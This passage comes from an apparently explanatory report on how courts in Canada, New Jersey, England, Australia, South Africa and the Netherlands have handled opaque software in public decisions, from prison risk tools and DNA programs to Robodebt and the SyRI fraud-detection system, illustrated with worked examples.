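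Wagner asked whether the service had taken reasonable steps, so Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong. A lower appeal court had required him to show that the tools probably gave false results for Indigenous people, which was almost impossible without the research that the service had failed to do. The service had known of the concern since 2000 and had stopped using other tools on Indigenous prisoners after researching them, but it had never checked these five. Wagner also relied on a provision that requires prison policies to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. To keep using the tools, the service had at least to investigate whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might then have to change how it used them or stop using them.

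The uncertainty that helped Ewert under the statute defeated his constitutional claims. To show that the service had arbitrarily limited his liberty, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk, and Hart's evidence did not prove this. His equality claim failed because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. He also proposed a new constitutional principle that the state must obey the law, but did not argue for it in detail.

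Wagner's minimum requirement can be met without seeing a tool's formula. Suppose a tool rates 100 Indigenous and 100 non-Indigenous prisoners as high risk, and researchers follow them all after release. If 40 of the Indigenous prisoners and 60 of the non-Indigenous prisoners reoffend, the same rating means a different level of risk for each group. Researchers could discover this about a secret tool, or one too complex for anyone to explain, if they had the scores and reliable records of reoffending. An individual prisoner could not learn from the result whether an assessor had scored him correctly.

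Wisconsin's lack of a validation study was a gap much like Canada's. The Wisconsin court only required a warning to mention it, while the Canadian court found the prison service in breach of its duty. The outcomes differed largely because Ewert could rely on a statute that made the service responsible for accuracy. Loomis had only constitutional arguments, and Ewert's constitutional arguments failed too.

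The Supreme Court of Canada only declared that the service had breached its duty. It did not overturn any decision about Ewert or restore the trial judge's order against using the tools' results on him. It set no deadline for the research, and Ewert would have to bring new proceedings to obtain anything more. The service had already delayed for years. Ewert first complained in April 2000, and the service promised an independent opinion that it never obtained. In 2005 it closed his complaint, saying a review was under way, and two courts then dismissed his case partly because of that review. The judge at his 2015 trial found no evidence that the service had finished the research.

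### New Jersey: access to the code

Validation may not be enough when software supplies evidence of guilt. Loomis could not use the rules on expert evidence because they do not apply at sentencing. They apply to trial evidence, and Corey Pickett relied on them to seek the source code of a DNA program.

Police arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017 and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele interprets very small or mixed samples. TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability if an unrelated person did. The program linked Pickett to the gun and the mask. Such a ratio depends on assumptions in the code, so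 an expert cannot simply compare it with a known true value.

Prosecutors argued that 36 validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals, had already shown the program to be reliable. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division found this evidence insufficient. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and wrote the code, was an author of six of the seven published studies, and none of the research had examined whether the code correctly carried out the method. The judges cited a New York program that had also passed validation studies, though a later review of its code found that it dropped some DNA data from its calculation without telling users.

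The prosecution had a good counterexample in STRmix, a rival program whose errors were first exposed by testing rather than by reading the code. The STRmix team (2021) also disputed some of what outside groups had told the court about its software. Tests and code review can each find faults that the other misses, so there is reason to allow both when someone's liberty depends on the result.

The judges ordered access to the code and development records under a protective order, which keeps them confidential. A defendant must first show a "particularized need". The trial judge then considers whether there is a rational basis for disclosure, including expert support, how specific the request is, how to protect the vendor's secrets, and any other factors particular to the case. The access must also be usable. The prosecution's terms would have let Pickett's expert read 170,000 lines of code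 only under supervision and take only handwritten notes. Perlin himself estimated that this could take more than eight years. The terms also imposed automatic liability of $1 million for any breach. The judges found no precedent for such rigid terms and left the details of a workable order to the trial judge.

Eighteen courts had previously refused independent access to TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges thought many of those courts had relied too readily on Perlin's testimony and on one another. Prosecutors asked for reconsideration within two weeks, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

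Later New Jersey rulings have kept the *Pickett* test without making access to code routine. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a Superior Court trial judge admitted STRmix evidence in a murder case after twelve days of testimony and argument. Computer scientists for the defence said a comprehensive review of the program was essential, but none had completed one for the hearing, and the judge found STRmix reliable without it.

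Facial recognition has raised the same issue. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed a refusal to give a defendant information about the software that had helped police identify him. The court ordered prosecutors to hand over thirteen items, according to Appellate Law NJ's *The Last Days of June in the Supreme Court* (2026). In *State of New Jersey v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected a "mechanical application" of that list. The Jersey Vindicator reports that defendants must generally receive basic information about a search, and that the search in this case had ranked some other people above Miles. For source code, the court applied the *Pickett* test. Miles did not yet know whether he needed the code, and the court left the question open until there was more evidence on the software's reliability.

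## England: a drug-cost model and police facial recognition

In 2008, the drug company Eisai asked the Court of Appeal in England for a copy of a model in which it could change the numbers. The model's results had counted against Eisai's product, and the company could already read its formulas. Eisai was asking for less than the access to TrueAllele's code that New Jersey judges ordered thirteen years later.

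### NICE's cost model

Eisai sold donepezil, which relieves the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease for a time in some patients. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised the National Health Service on which treatments were worth their cost. It compared them by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit that combines length and quality of life. NICE generally accepted treatments that cost up to about £20,000 per QALY and rarely recommended any above £30,000.

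Researchers in Southampton built the model for the Alzheimer's drugs as an Excel spreadsheet. The High Court's *Eisai Ltd. v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2007) shows how much the result depended on assumptions. The first estimate for donepezil was about £94,000 per QALY. After companies and other consultees objected, NICE's committee chose assumptions more favourable to the drugs, and the figure fell to £54,000. Further adjustments, and limiting treatment to patients with moderately severe disease, brought it to between £31,000 and £38,000. NICE recommended the drugs only for that group.

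A made-up example shows why a company would want to run such a model itself. Suppose that a drug costs £3,000 more per patient than ordinary care, saves £600 by delaying the move to a nursing home, and adds 0.05 QALYs. Its cost per QALY is

(3,000 − 600) / 0.05 = £48,000

If the delay is really three times as long and saves £1,800, the figure drops to £24,000. Anyone can redo this sum by hand, but in a full model, one assumption about how fast patients decline may affect costs and quality of life in every later year. The practical way to test that assumption is to type in another value and let the spreadsheet recalculate, which economists call a sensitivity analysis.

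NICE offered consultees a "read-only" copy of the model. NICE's technical witness said that, despite the name, users could run the model and trace its formulas. But they could not run sensitivity analyses. Eisai asked for a fully executable copy in February 2005, and NICE refused within a week.

### Why fairness required a working copy

NICE had a reasonable case. It had published the results of its own sensitivity analyses, and no consultee in any earlier appraisal had appealed over the lack of an executable model. Even without one, Eisai had submitted detailed criticisms, including an 18-page expert critique. Typically only about two members of NICE's own committee saw an executable version. The High Court judge, Linda Dobbs, found the process fair.

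The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008). Lord Justice Richards accepted that NICE had been remarkably open, but said that this "cuts both ways", because it also showed how important the exercise was. Without a working copy, companies were at a significant disadvantage in challenging the reliability of a model that was central to the decision. NICE estimated that releasing one would add two or three months, but Richards gave this little weight in an already long process and wrote that courts should be very slow to let administrative considerations override fairness. According to Casemine's summary of the case, the court also rejected NICE's confidentiality argument, partly because the government had commissioned and paid for the model.

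NICE had to send the executable model to all consultees and give them 42 days to comment, PharmaTimes reported in *NICE Aricept court ruling*. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to hear an appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release executable models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*. Few rulings on opaque software have changed an agency's general practice so quickly.

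A working copy of the model lets a challenger go beyond the replication that a federal judge later required in Houston. Reproducing NICE's £54,000 figure confirms the arithmetic, but a company that also changes the inputs can show that the result depends on a doubtful assumption. This method is less powerful against a trained model, because many of its assumptions come from its training data, and changing the inputs does not change them.

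The ruling is also narrower than it may look. Brasted and Dedman point out in *A model consultation* that Richards applied settled principles of consultation to particular facts. Those facts included an unusually open procedure and a company with experts who could use the spreadsheet, neither of which a benefit claimant would have.

The High Court considered confidentiality again in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009). NICE had withheld its osteoporosis model entirely because the model used unpublished risk equations that Professor John Kanis had supplied in confidence. Mr Justice Holman held that NICE could not simply break its promise of confidentiality. NICE's chairman told the court that refusing all confidential data would harm patients, because there may be little other data on a new drug.

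### How South Wales Police matched faces

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged software whose workings even its user did not know in detail. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018, and Bridges said he had been within range both times. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how the system worked:

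- Officers compiled a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, mainly from custody photographs, and the software converted each face into numerical measurements.
- Cameras filmed passers-by, and the software found each face in the video and measured it in the same way.
- The software compared the two sets of measurements and gave each pair a similarity score.
- If a score passed a set threshold, the software alerted an officer, who compared the images and decided whether colleagues should approach the person.

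A lower threshold produces more false alarms, and a higher one misses more people on the watchlist. The force may have scanned about 500,000 faces in some 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. The system almost immediately deleted the measurements of everyone it did not match.

Bridges lost in the High Court but won his appeal on three of five grounds. The police had interfered with his private life without an adequate basis in law, because their policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category, people about whom "intelligence is required", could have covered anyone of interest to the police. For the same reason, the force's data protection impact assessment, which the law requires for risky uses of personal data, was also deficient. The judges could decide both points without examining the software.

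### The duty to know whether the software is biased

The third successful ground concerned what the police knew about their tool. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that facial recognition programs can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others, and that the police had never properly found out whether their software, NeoFace Watch, did so. He did not allege that NeoFace Watch was biased.

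The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in this claim because there was no firm evidence that NeoFace Watch was biased. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning because the duty exists to keep public bodies from overlooking such a problem, and it includes taking reasonable steps to find out what they do not yet know. Like the Canadian prisoner Jeffrey Ewert, Bridges could therefore win without proving that the tool was faulty.

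The force relied on three kinds of evidence. The first was that an officer checked every match. The judges answered that people also misidentify strangers, and that checking individual matches did not show whether the software was biased.

The force also had figures from one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5 percent of the false alerts concerned white people, almost the same share as among the correct ones. But Edgell did not know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert. Suppose that there were 200 false alerts, 197 of them for white people, which is also 98.5 percent. If 19,700 white people and 100 others had passed, the false-alarm rates would be

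197 / 19,700 = 1 percent and 3 / 100 = 3 percent

The others would face three times the risk, and Edgell's figures would look the same. The police could not recover the missing numbers because the system had deleted the data to protect people's privacy, but they could have arranged a separate test on people whose sex and ethnicity they knew.

The vendor's witness, Paul Roberts, said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release its exact make-up or sources, calling them commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that such general assurances were not enough to rule out bias. Without deciding which expert was right, the judges held that the vendor's secrecy "may be understandable" but did not enable the force to meet its own duty, which it could not delegate.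 The force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

As in Houston, the vendor kept its secret and the public body bore the legal consequences. But the standard of intelligibility differs because it concerns what the authority must know, and Bridges himself gained no right to inspect anything. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, described the underlying issue as whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm. *Bridges* puts at least the initial burden on the government, which is sensible because a passer-by cannot test police software.

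The judges granted only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which both sides had agreed was enough. They did not prohibit police from using live facial recognition, find that NeoFace Watch was biased, specify how a force should test such software, or order the vendor to disclose its data.

### Facial recognition after *Bridges*

Police continued to use facial recognition, and London's Metropolitan Police adopted a revised policy in September 2024. Earlier that year, the force's system had matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a picture of his brother on a watchlist. The human check then failed in the way the *Bridges* judges had warned it might. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

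Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the new policy, but the High Court ruled against them in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The policy allows live facial recognition in only three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and critical sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation. The judges held that these rules filled the gaps found in *Bridges*.

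The claimants did not argue that the force had breached the equality duty or that the policy was disproportionate. The court described the risk of race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026) therefore stresses in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* how much the narrow challenge left unanswered. Big Brother Watch said in *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* that it supported Thompson in seeking to appeal.

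*Bridges* has thus visibly affected written policies, but its requirement that forces know their software has not yet faced a comparable test. *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, describes *Thompson* as the first time in more than five years that the courts have discussed AI in public decisions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised a related problem, finding that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that those organisations are often less able to identify the risks.

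### Article 22C and the human in the decision

The judges in *Bridges* did not accept that a human check could replace knowledge of the tool, but under newer data protection rules, human involvement can exempt a decision from the strongest safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Article 22C into the UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Article 22C replaced the previous Article 22 and has applied since 5 February 2026.

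Article 22C covers decisions based at least partly on personal data that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and involve "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must give the person information about the decision, let them comment on it, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. The article does not specify how detailed the information must be. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the data protection regulator expects in its draft guidance that the information will be specific to the decision.

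If software automatically cuts Mrs Dunn's housing benefit because she scored 71, she has all four rights. If a caseworker reads her file, considers the score and then makes the cut, Article 22C gives her none of them, because the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing. A caseworker who merely signs whatever the software recommends is probably not meaningfully involved. The difficult cases are those in which an official considers the file but gives great weight to a score she cannot assess. The Act also lets ministers change the boundary by specifying in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

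Similar rules for the police in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, took full effect on the same day. They would seldom apply to a stop prompted by facial recognition if an officer properly compares the images first.

### The duty to inquire

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, uses an older rule to cover decisions that officials make with AI's help. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but the minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the new council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked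 himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself adequately.

Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation must likewise inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case. The amount of inquiry required would depend on the statute and on how far the official relies on the system. This duty would extend the central idea of *Bridges* beyond discrimination to all kinds of error. Officials could often meet it with test results, even if nobody could explain the model.

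The weakness is that judges mostly let the authority decide how much to inquire. They step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, even if further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks the standard can work, because a system's reliability may be so central to a decision that ignoring it is irrational.

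Mrs Dunn would have a reasonable argument if her caseworker relied mainly on the score and the office had never asked how often scores above 70 were wrong. If the office had asked, and the vendor had sent a study of tenants in another city, a judge could well find that the office had done enough, though a local study would have been better. The judge could reach that finding even if the software performed badly on the office's own tenants.

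## Australia and South Africa: welfare systems struck down without opening the software

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services advised that the calculation planned for the government's debt-recovery software might not be consistent with social security law. The government introduced it anyway in July 2015, and the scheme became known as Robodebt. By the time it ended in November 2019, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

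### How averaging created debts

Many Australian benefits depend on recipients' fortnightly income, which they report themselves. The tax office's income figures covered longer periods, so Robodebt divided them evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software flagged a possible overpayment.

Suppose that Ms Reid earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income from January to June, and receives $550 a fortnight. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, so the software assumes that in every fortnight she earned

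26,000 / 26 = $1,000

Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. An income of $1,000 would therefore reduce it by $450, and over the 13 fortnights on benefits her apparent debt is

13 × 450 = $5,850

She owes nothing. The method is accurate only for people with steady wages. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement over the scheme in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), thought it should have been obvious to senior officials that many benefit recipients have casual or intermittent work.

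The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The government would normally have to show that Ms Reid owed it money, but under Robodebt she had to explain the discrepancy. If she could not find her old payslips, or never received the letter, the government used her average income to calculate a debt. It could then deduct the debt from later benefits, take her tax refund or recover money from her bank account.

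### Amato's case and the class action

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, discovered her $2,754 debt in January 2019. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Centrelink, the benefits agency, had sent notices to an old address and then seized her $1,700 tax refund. The debt came from averaging her income for the 2012 financial year, so she would have needed payslips about seven years old to disprove it.

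Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes Amato's test case in the Federal Court. She continued the case after the government cut her debt to $1.48 in September 2019. The government conceded shortly before the hearing that November, and Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times reports that, according to the orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, averaging could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the alleged amount. The government also accepted that the 10 percent penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful.

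The agreed orders set little precedent, but the case had a much greater practical effect. Global Government Forum's *Australian court case reveals flaws in 'robo-debt' benefits programme* reports that, shortly before the concession, the responsible minister announced that Centrelink would stop calculating debts from averaged income alone and would use payslips or bank statements.

A class action filed the same month sought the return of the money and damages for negligence. Murphy approved a settlement in June 2021. The government agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, on top of refunding what it had collected. The $112 million came to less than $300 for each person who had paid. The government did not admit liability, but it consented to declarations that a debt decision based solely on averaged tax data was invalid unless there was evidence that the person had probably earned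 a constant income, or something else to support the assumed figure.

Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he was inclined to see a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023 and made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members used these documents to seek an appeal against the 2021 settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

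The parties reached a further settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it in June 2026. The government must pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is for compensation. People it wrongly collected money from can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or an individual assessment, which may result in a larger payment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death. The New Daily (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

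Beach thought the case against the officials was especially strong for the period after early 2017. But the parties settled, so no court has found that any of them committed misfeasance in public office, the tort of knowingly or recklessly abusing public power.

### Why no court ruled on opacity

As in Arkansas, the challengers to Robodebt won on a ground that did not depend on how well anyone understood the software. Nobody had to inspect the code, and no judge had to decide whether recipients could understand their letters. Ms Reid's debt would still have been invalid if Centrelink had sent her the whole calculation with a clear explanation, because the law required the calculation to use her income for each fortnight, and an annual average was not evidence of that income. A program that nobody could understand would have produced no debt if it had correctly used her fortnightly wages.

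Opacity still helped the scheme survive. The Royal Commission's findings, quoted in Beach, show that even Cabinet did not get a clear account of it. The Department of Social Services had advised that the plan would need new legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal left out averaging and stated that legislation was unnecessary and that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A minister who read only that document could not have discovered the legal problem.

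Recipients could challenge their debts in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and its members repeatedly rejected averaging. These rulings came from the tribunal's first tier, which heard cases in private and did not normally publish its decisions. The department did not appeal them to the second tier, whose decisions were generally public. A successful challenge therefore removed only that recipient's debt. The department kept using the software, and later recipients had no published ruling to cite.

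Few recipients were able to challenge the government. Murphy wrote of a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between them and the government. The Royal Commission also found that from 2017 the responsible minister used information about recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism. In its view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, almost three years before the government stopped it.

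### Whether a computer can make a decision

In Australia, much of judicial review also depends on there being a "decision" to review. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a computer system, which produced a letter that he did not check. The letter said Pintarich could settle his tax debt, including interest, with a lump sum of about $839,000. He paid, but the tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

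The Full Court of the Federal Court ruled against him by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter looked like a decision to waive the remaining interest, but the officer had never reached that conclusion. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology. He thought it would undermine good administration to let an authority disown its letter because of what an official had or had not thought.

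Pintarich wanted the letter to bind the tax office, whereas most people who challenge software want its result overturned. The majority's reasoning could hurt them too. If a program cut Mrs Dunn's housing benefit and sent the letter without anyone considering her file, an authority could argue that nobody had made a decision, so the court had nothing to review. If the court agreed, she would lose her remedy because no human had been involved, which would be perverse.

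This risk depends on the statute. Australian social security law treats a decision made by an approved computer program as the decision of the department's head, so the problem does not arise for benefits. A legislature can add the same provision to any law that permits automation. Without such a provision, *Pintarich* leaves room for a dispute over whether an automated result legally counts as a decision, even if the result was right.

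### South Africa: every deposit as income

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars. Regulations from April 2022 allowed people to apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then checked automatically whether they were poor enough:

- It looked for applicants in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, as a sign that they might have other income.
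- It asked banks how much money had entered an applicant's account that month, and rejected anyone above the threshold, which has been 624 rand since August 2022.
- If the two checks conflicted, the bank's figure prevailed.

Suppose Thandi earns 450 rand a month washing clothes, and her sister sends her 300 rand to pay the sister's electricity bill. The bank reports deposits of 750 rand, so the system rejects Thandi even though her income is well below the threshold. If she passes the 300 rand to her husband to pay the bill, and he has also applied, the same money counts against him too.

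Thandi could appeal, but again only online and without new evidence, so she could not send a message from her sister explaining the deposit. The appeal tribunal would see the same 750 rand and would probably repeat the mistake.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a social security campaign group, challenged the regulations. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria agreed with them on nearly every point. He interpreted "income" as money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and "financial support" as other regular money the person has a legal right to receive. The sister's 300 rand is neither, so the bank check applied a different test from the one in the regulations. The challengers could prove this without examining the software, because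 the government openly defended counting every deposit.

This interpretation could not resolve the whole case. The Australian government had no law that allowed averaging, but South Africa's regulations expressly provided for database and bank checks. Twala therefore had to find the regulations themselves unlawful, and he did so based on the constitutional rights to social assistance and equality. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. The challengers cited a 2021 estimate that old employment data could lead the agency to reject 35 percent of eligible applicants. The government thought applicants should keep their entries current. The judge called this absurd because the databases belonged to the government.

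The National Treasury had a more serious argument for the bank checks. It said that a programme for millions of people needs protection against fraud, that no other method shows a person's means as reliably, and that appeals can correct mistakes. The last point is weaker because the government conceded in court that the appeals were too narrow and should allow new evidence.

Twala went further and found that the government was using these barriers to save money by keeping eligible people out. Approvals had fallen from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the decline in recipients to the digital application process. But the April regulations also lowered the income threshold from 595 to 350 rand, so the fall in approvals does not measure how many people the software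 excluded. The government's budget is better evidence for the judge's finding, because it covered no more than 10.5 million people when the government itself estimated that 18.3 million were eligible.

His main orders on the application process were that:

- people must be able to apply at the agency's offices as well as online;
- the agency must use the court's definitions of income and financial support;
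- the provisions for database and bank checks are invalid;
- the ban on new evidence in appeals is invalid.

He also declared the grant amount and the income threshold unconstitutional, and gave the government four months to produce plans to raise both and end payment delays. The government had asked for about two years.

The order against bank checks is arguably broader than it needed to be. As a fallback, the challengers had proposed that SASSA report to the court on how it would fix the checks and ignore their results until it had done so. A bank check that only prompted an official to ask Thandi about the 300 rand would fit the judge's definition of income. He accepted similar reasoning for two questions on the application form about gifts and other money, holding that SASSA could ask them as long as it did not treat every answer as income.

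### The pending appeal

Twala allowed the government to appeal in March 2025, and under South African law an appeal normally suspends the orders. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers called a 33 percent rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and a 99 percent rejection rate for appeals a "massive red flag". A high rejection rate is what one would expect if appellants could not submit new evidence, though it could also mean that most appeals were weak.

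At the hearing, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons 2026, *South Africa*). The judges questioned whether people who could not afford a phone should have to apply online. They could in principle uphold the orders on applications and appeals but overturn those on the grant's value. Even then, accurate checks would cost money if they let in more eligible people.

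The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About eight million people were receiving the grant. The government had postponed a permanent income support policy because officials had designed it around the disputed rules and might have to revise it.

### Legality as a standard

The Australian and South African cases suggest a two-part standard. The software must apply the legal rule, and an appeal must be able to correct the result when it does not. To show that the first part was not met, Ms Reid needs to show only that the legal test is her income in March, that she had none, and that the government assumed $1,000 a fortnight, however complex the software that produced that figure.

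The legality argument depends on what the statute says. If Parliament had authorised averaging, as the department's advice contemplated, Amato would have lost her main ground. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* that Australia has no federal human rights charter, so people there must rely on administrative law. The challengers to SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, could invoke the European Convention, and the South African challengers could invoke their constitution. The legality argument also offers less help where a statute sets no definite rule. A court can compare a calculated income with the statutory definition, but a law that tells officials to investigate "high-risk" claimants gives the court little to compare a score against.

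The second part needs more than a formal right of appeal. Thandi's tribunal had to be able to consider evidence that the software had ignored. Australia's tribunal could do that and cancelled individual debts, but the department kept using the calculation that had produced them. If the tribunal's decisions had been published, other recipients could have used them. If the department had been required to appeal adverse rulings or follow them in similar cases, it would have had to defend averaging in public or stop using it, perhaps as early as 2017.

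## The Netherlands: the SyRI welfare-fraud system

In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest general administrative court, reviewed permits for six farms near protected peatland. The provincial authority had granted the permits using AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a farm will deposit on nature reserves. Anyone could use AERIUS on a public website, which also offered 190 factsheets about its data and methods. The judges nevertheless thought that decisions based on AERIUS and the policy behind it could be a "black box" to people who wanted to challenge them.

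### Checking the assumptions behind a permit

The government's nitrogen programme let farms expand because ministers expected total nitrogen deposition to fall. They forecast a drop of 385 mol per hectare per year, from 1,830 in 2012 to 1,445 in 2030. Only about 75 of this would come from the programme's own measures, and ministers expected the rest to come from existing policy and cleaner technology. An environmental group objected that the measured concentration of ammonia, a nitrogen compound, had stopped falling in 2000. The provincial authority answered that the forecast took this into account, but in Raad van State (2017) the judges found nothing in the documents that showed how.

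A safety margin had the same defect. Ministers had based the forecast on economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, which they described as deliberately high, but they did not state in the programme what growth they expected. The margin was 0.8 percentage points if they expected 1.7 percent growth, but only 0.1 if they expected 2.4 percent, and a small disappointment elsewhere could use up a margin that small.

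The court required the ministers to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, on time and without being asked, so that other people or their experts could assess and dispute them and judges could review the permits. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, traces the rule to earlier cases about noise. In a 2015 case on a ring road in Groningen, the minister admitted that an expert could not reproduce the noise calculations from the published maps, but said objectors could have made an appointment to see the data. The court held that the minister should have supplied the data without being asked, digitally if they were too bulky to print, or at least said where people could inspect them.

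Benhadi also shows why a list of inputs is not enough. In a 2014 case, someone entered a peak-noise correction that the rules did not allow, but the software ignored it. An objector who saw only the inputs would have found an error that had no effect on the result.

The nitrogen programme eventually failed for a different reason. In Raad van State (2019), after the EU Court of Justice had answered questions about nature protection law, the Dutch judges ruled that authorities could not use the programme to grant permits.

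The Supreme Court, which hears final appeals in tax cases, adopted much the same disclosure rule in August 2018 in a dispute over a property's taxable value. Models for such valuations use market data and the characteristics of each property, according to *Van black box naar glass box* (2023). The court held that if a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process and a citizen wants to check it, the authority must make its choices, data and assumptions transparent and verifiable. Otherwise the two sides would not be on an equal footing in court.

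This rule can create pressure to change the valuation method itself. For some buildings, valuers start with the replacement cost and subtract an amount for ageing, down to an assumed residual value. Suppose a building would cost €1 million to replace and is halfway through its useful life. If the residual value is €200,000, the building has lost half of €800,000 and is worth €600,000. If the residual value is zero, it is worth €500,000. In Parket bij de Hoge Raad (2023), an Advocate General, who advises the Supreme Court, suggested that policymakers look for a verifiable way to derive residual values from market data. If they could not find one, he wrote, it might be time to set the residual value at zero.

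### How SyRI selected people

Both rulings help people contest decisions they have received. Officials used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") at an earlier stage, when choosing whom to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law.

It grew out of older data-matching projects. One of them, which began in 2005, compared the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their water consumption. After the data protection authority criticised the project, the investigation service created a separate environment for matching files, known as the "black box". Legislation authorised SyRI from 2014. The judgment of the District Court of The Hague, Rechtbank Den Haag (2020), describes the procedure:

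- Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, a benefits agency and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. They could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts, education, pensions, benefits and health insurance.
- A separate agency combined their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
- Software compared the coded records with a risk model. Each risk indicator that applied added points, and less probable indicators added more. A total that reached a set cut-off was a potential hit.
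- The agency restored the identities behind the hits and sent those records to the labour inspectorate, where analysts decided which ones were worth investigating.
- The minister sent risk reports on the remaining people to the participating bodies, and could also give them to police and prosecutors on request.

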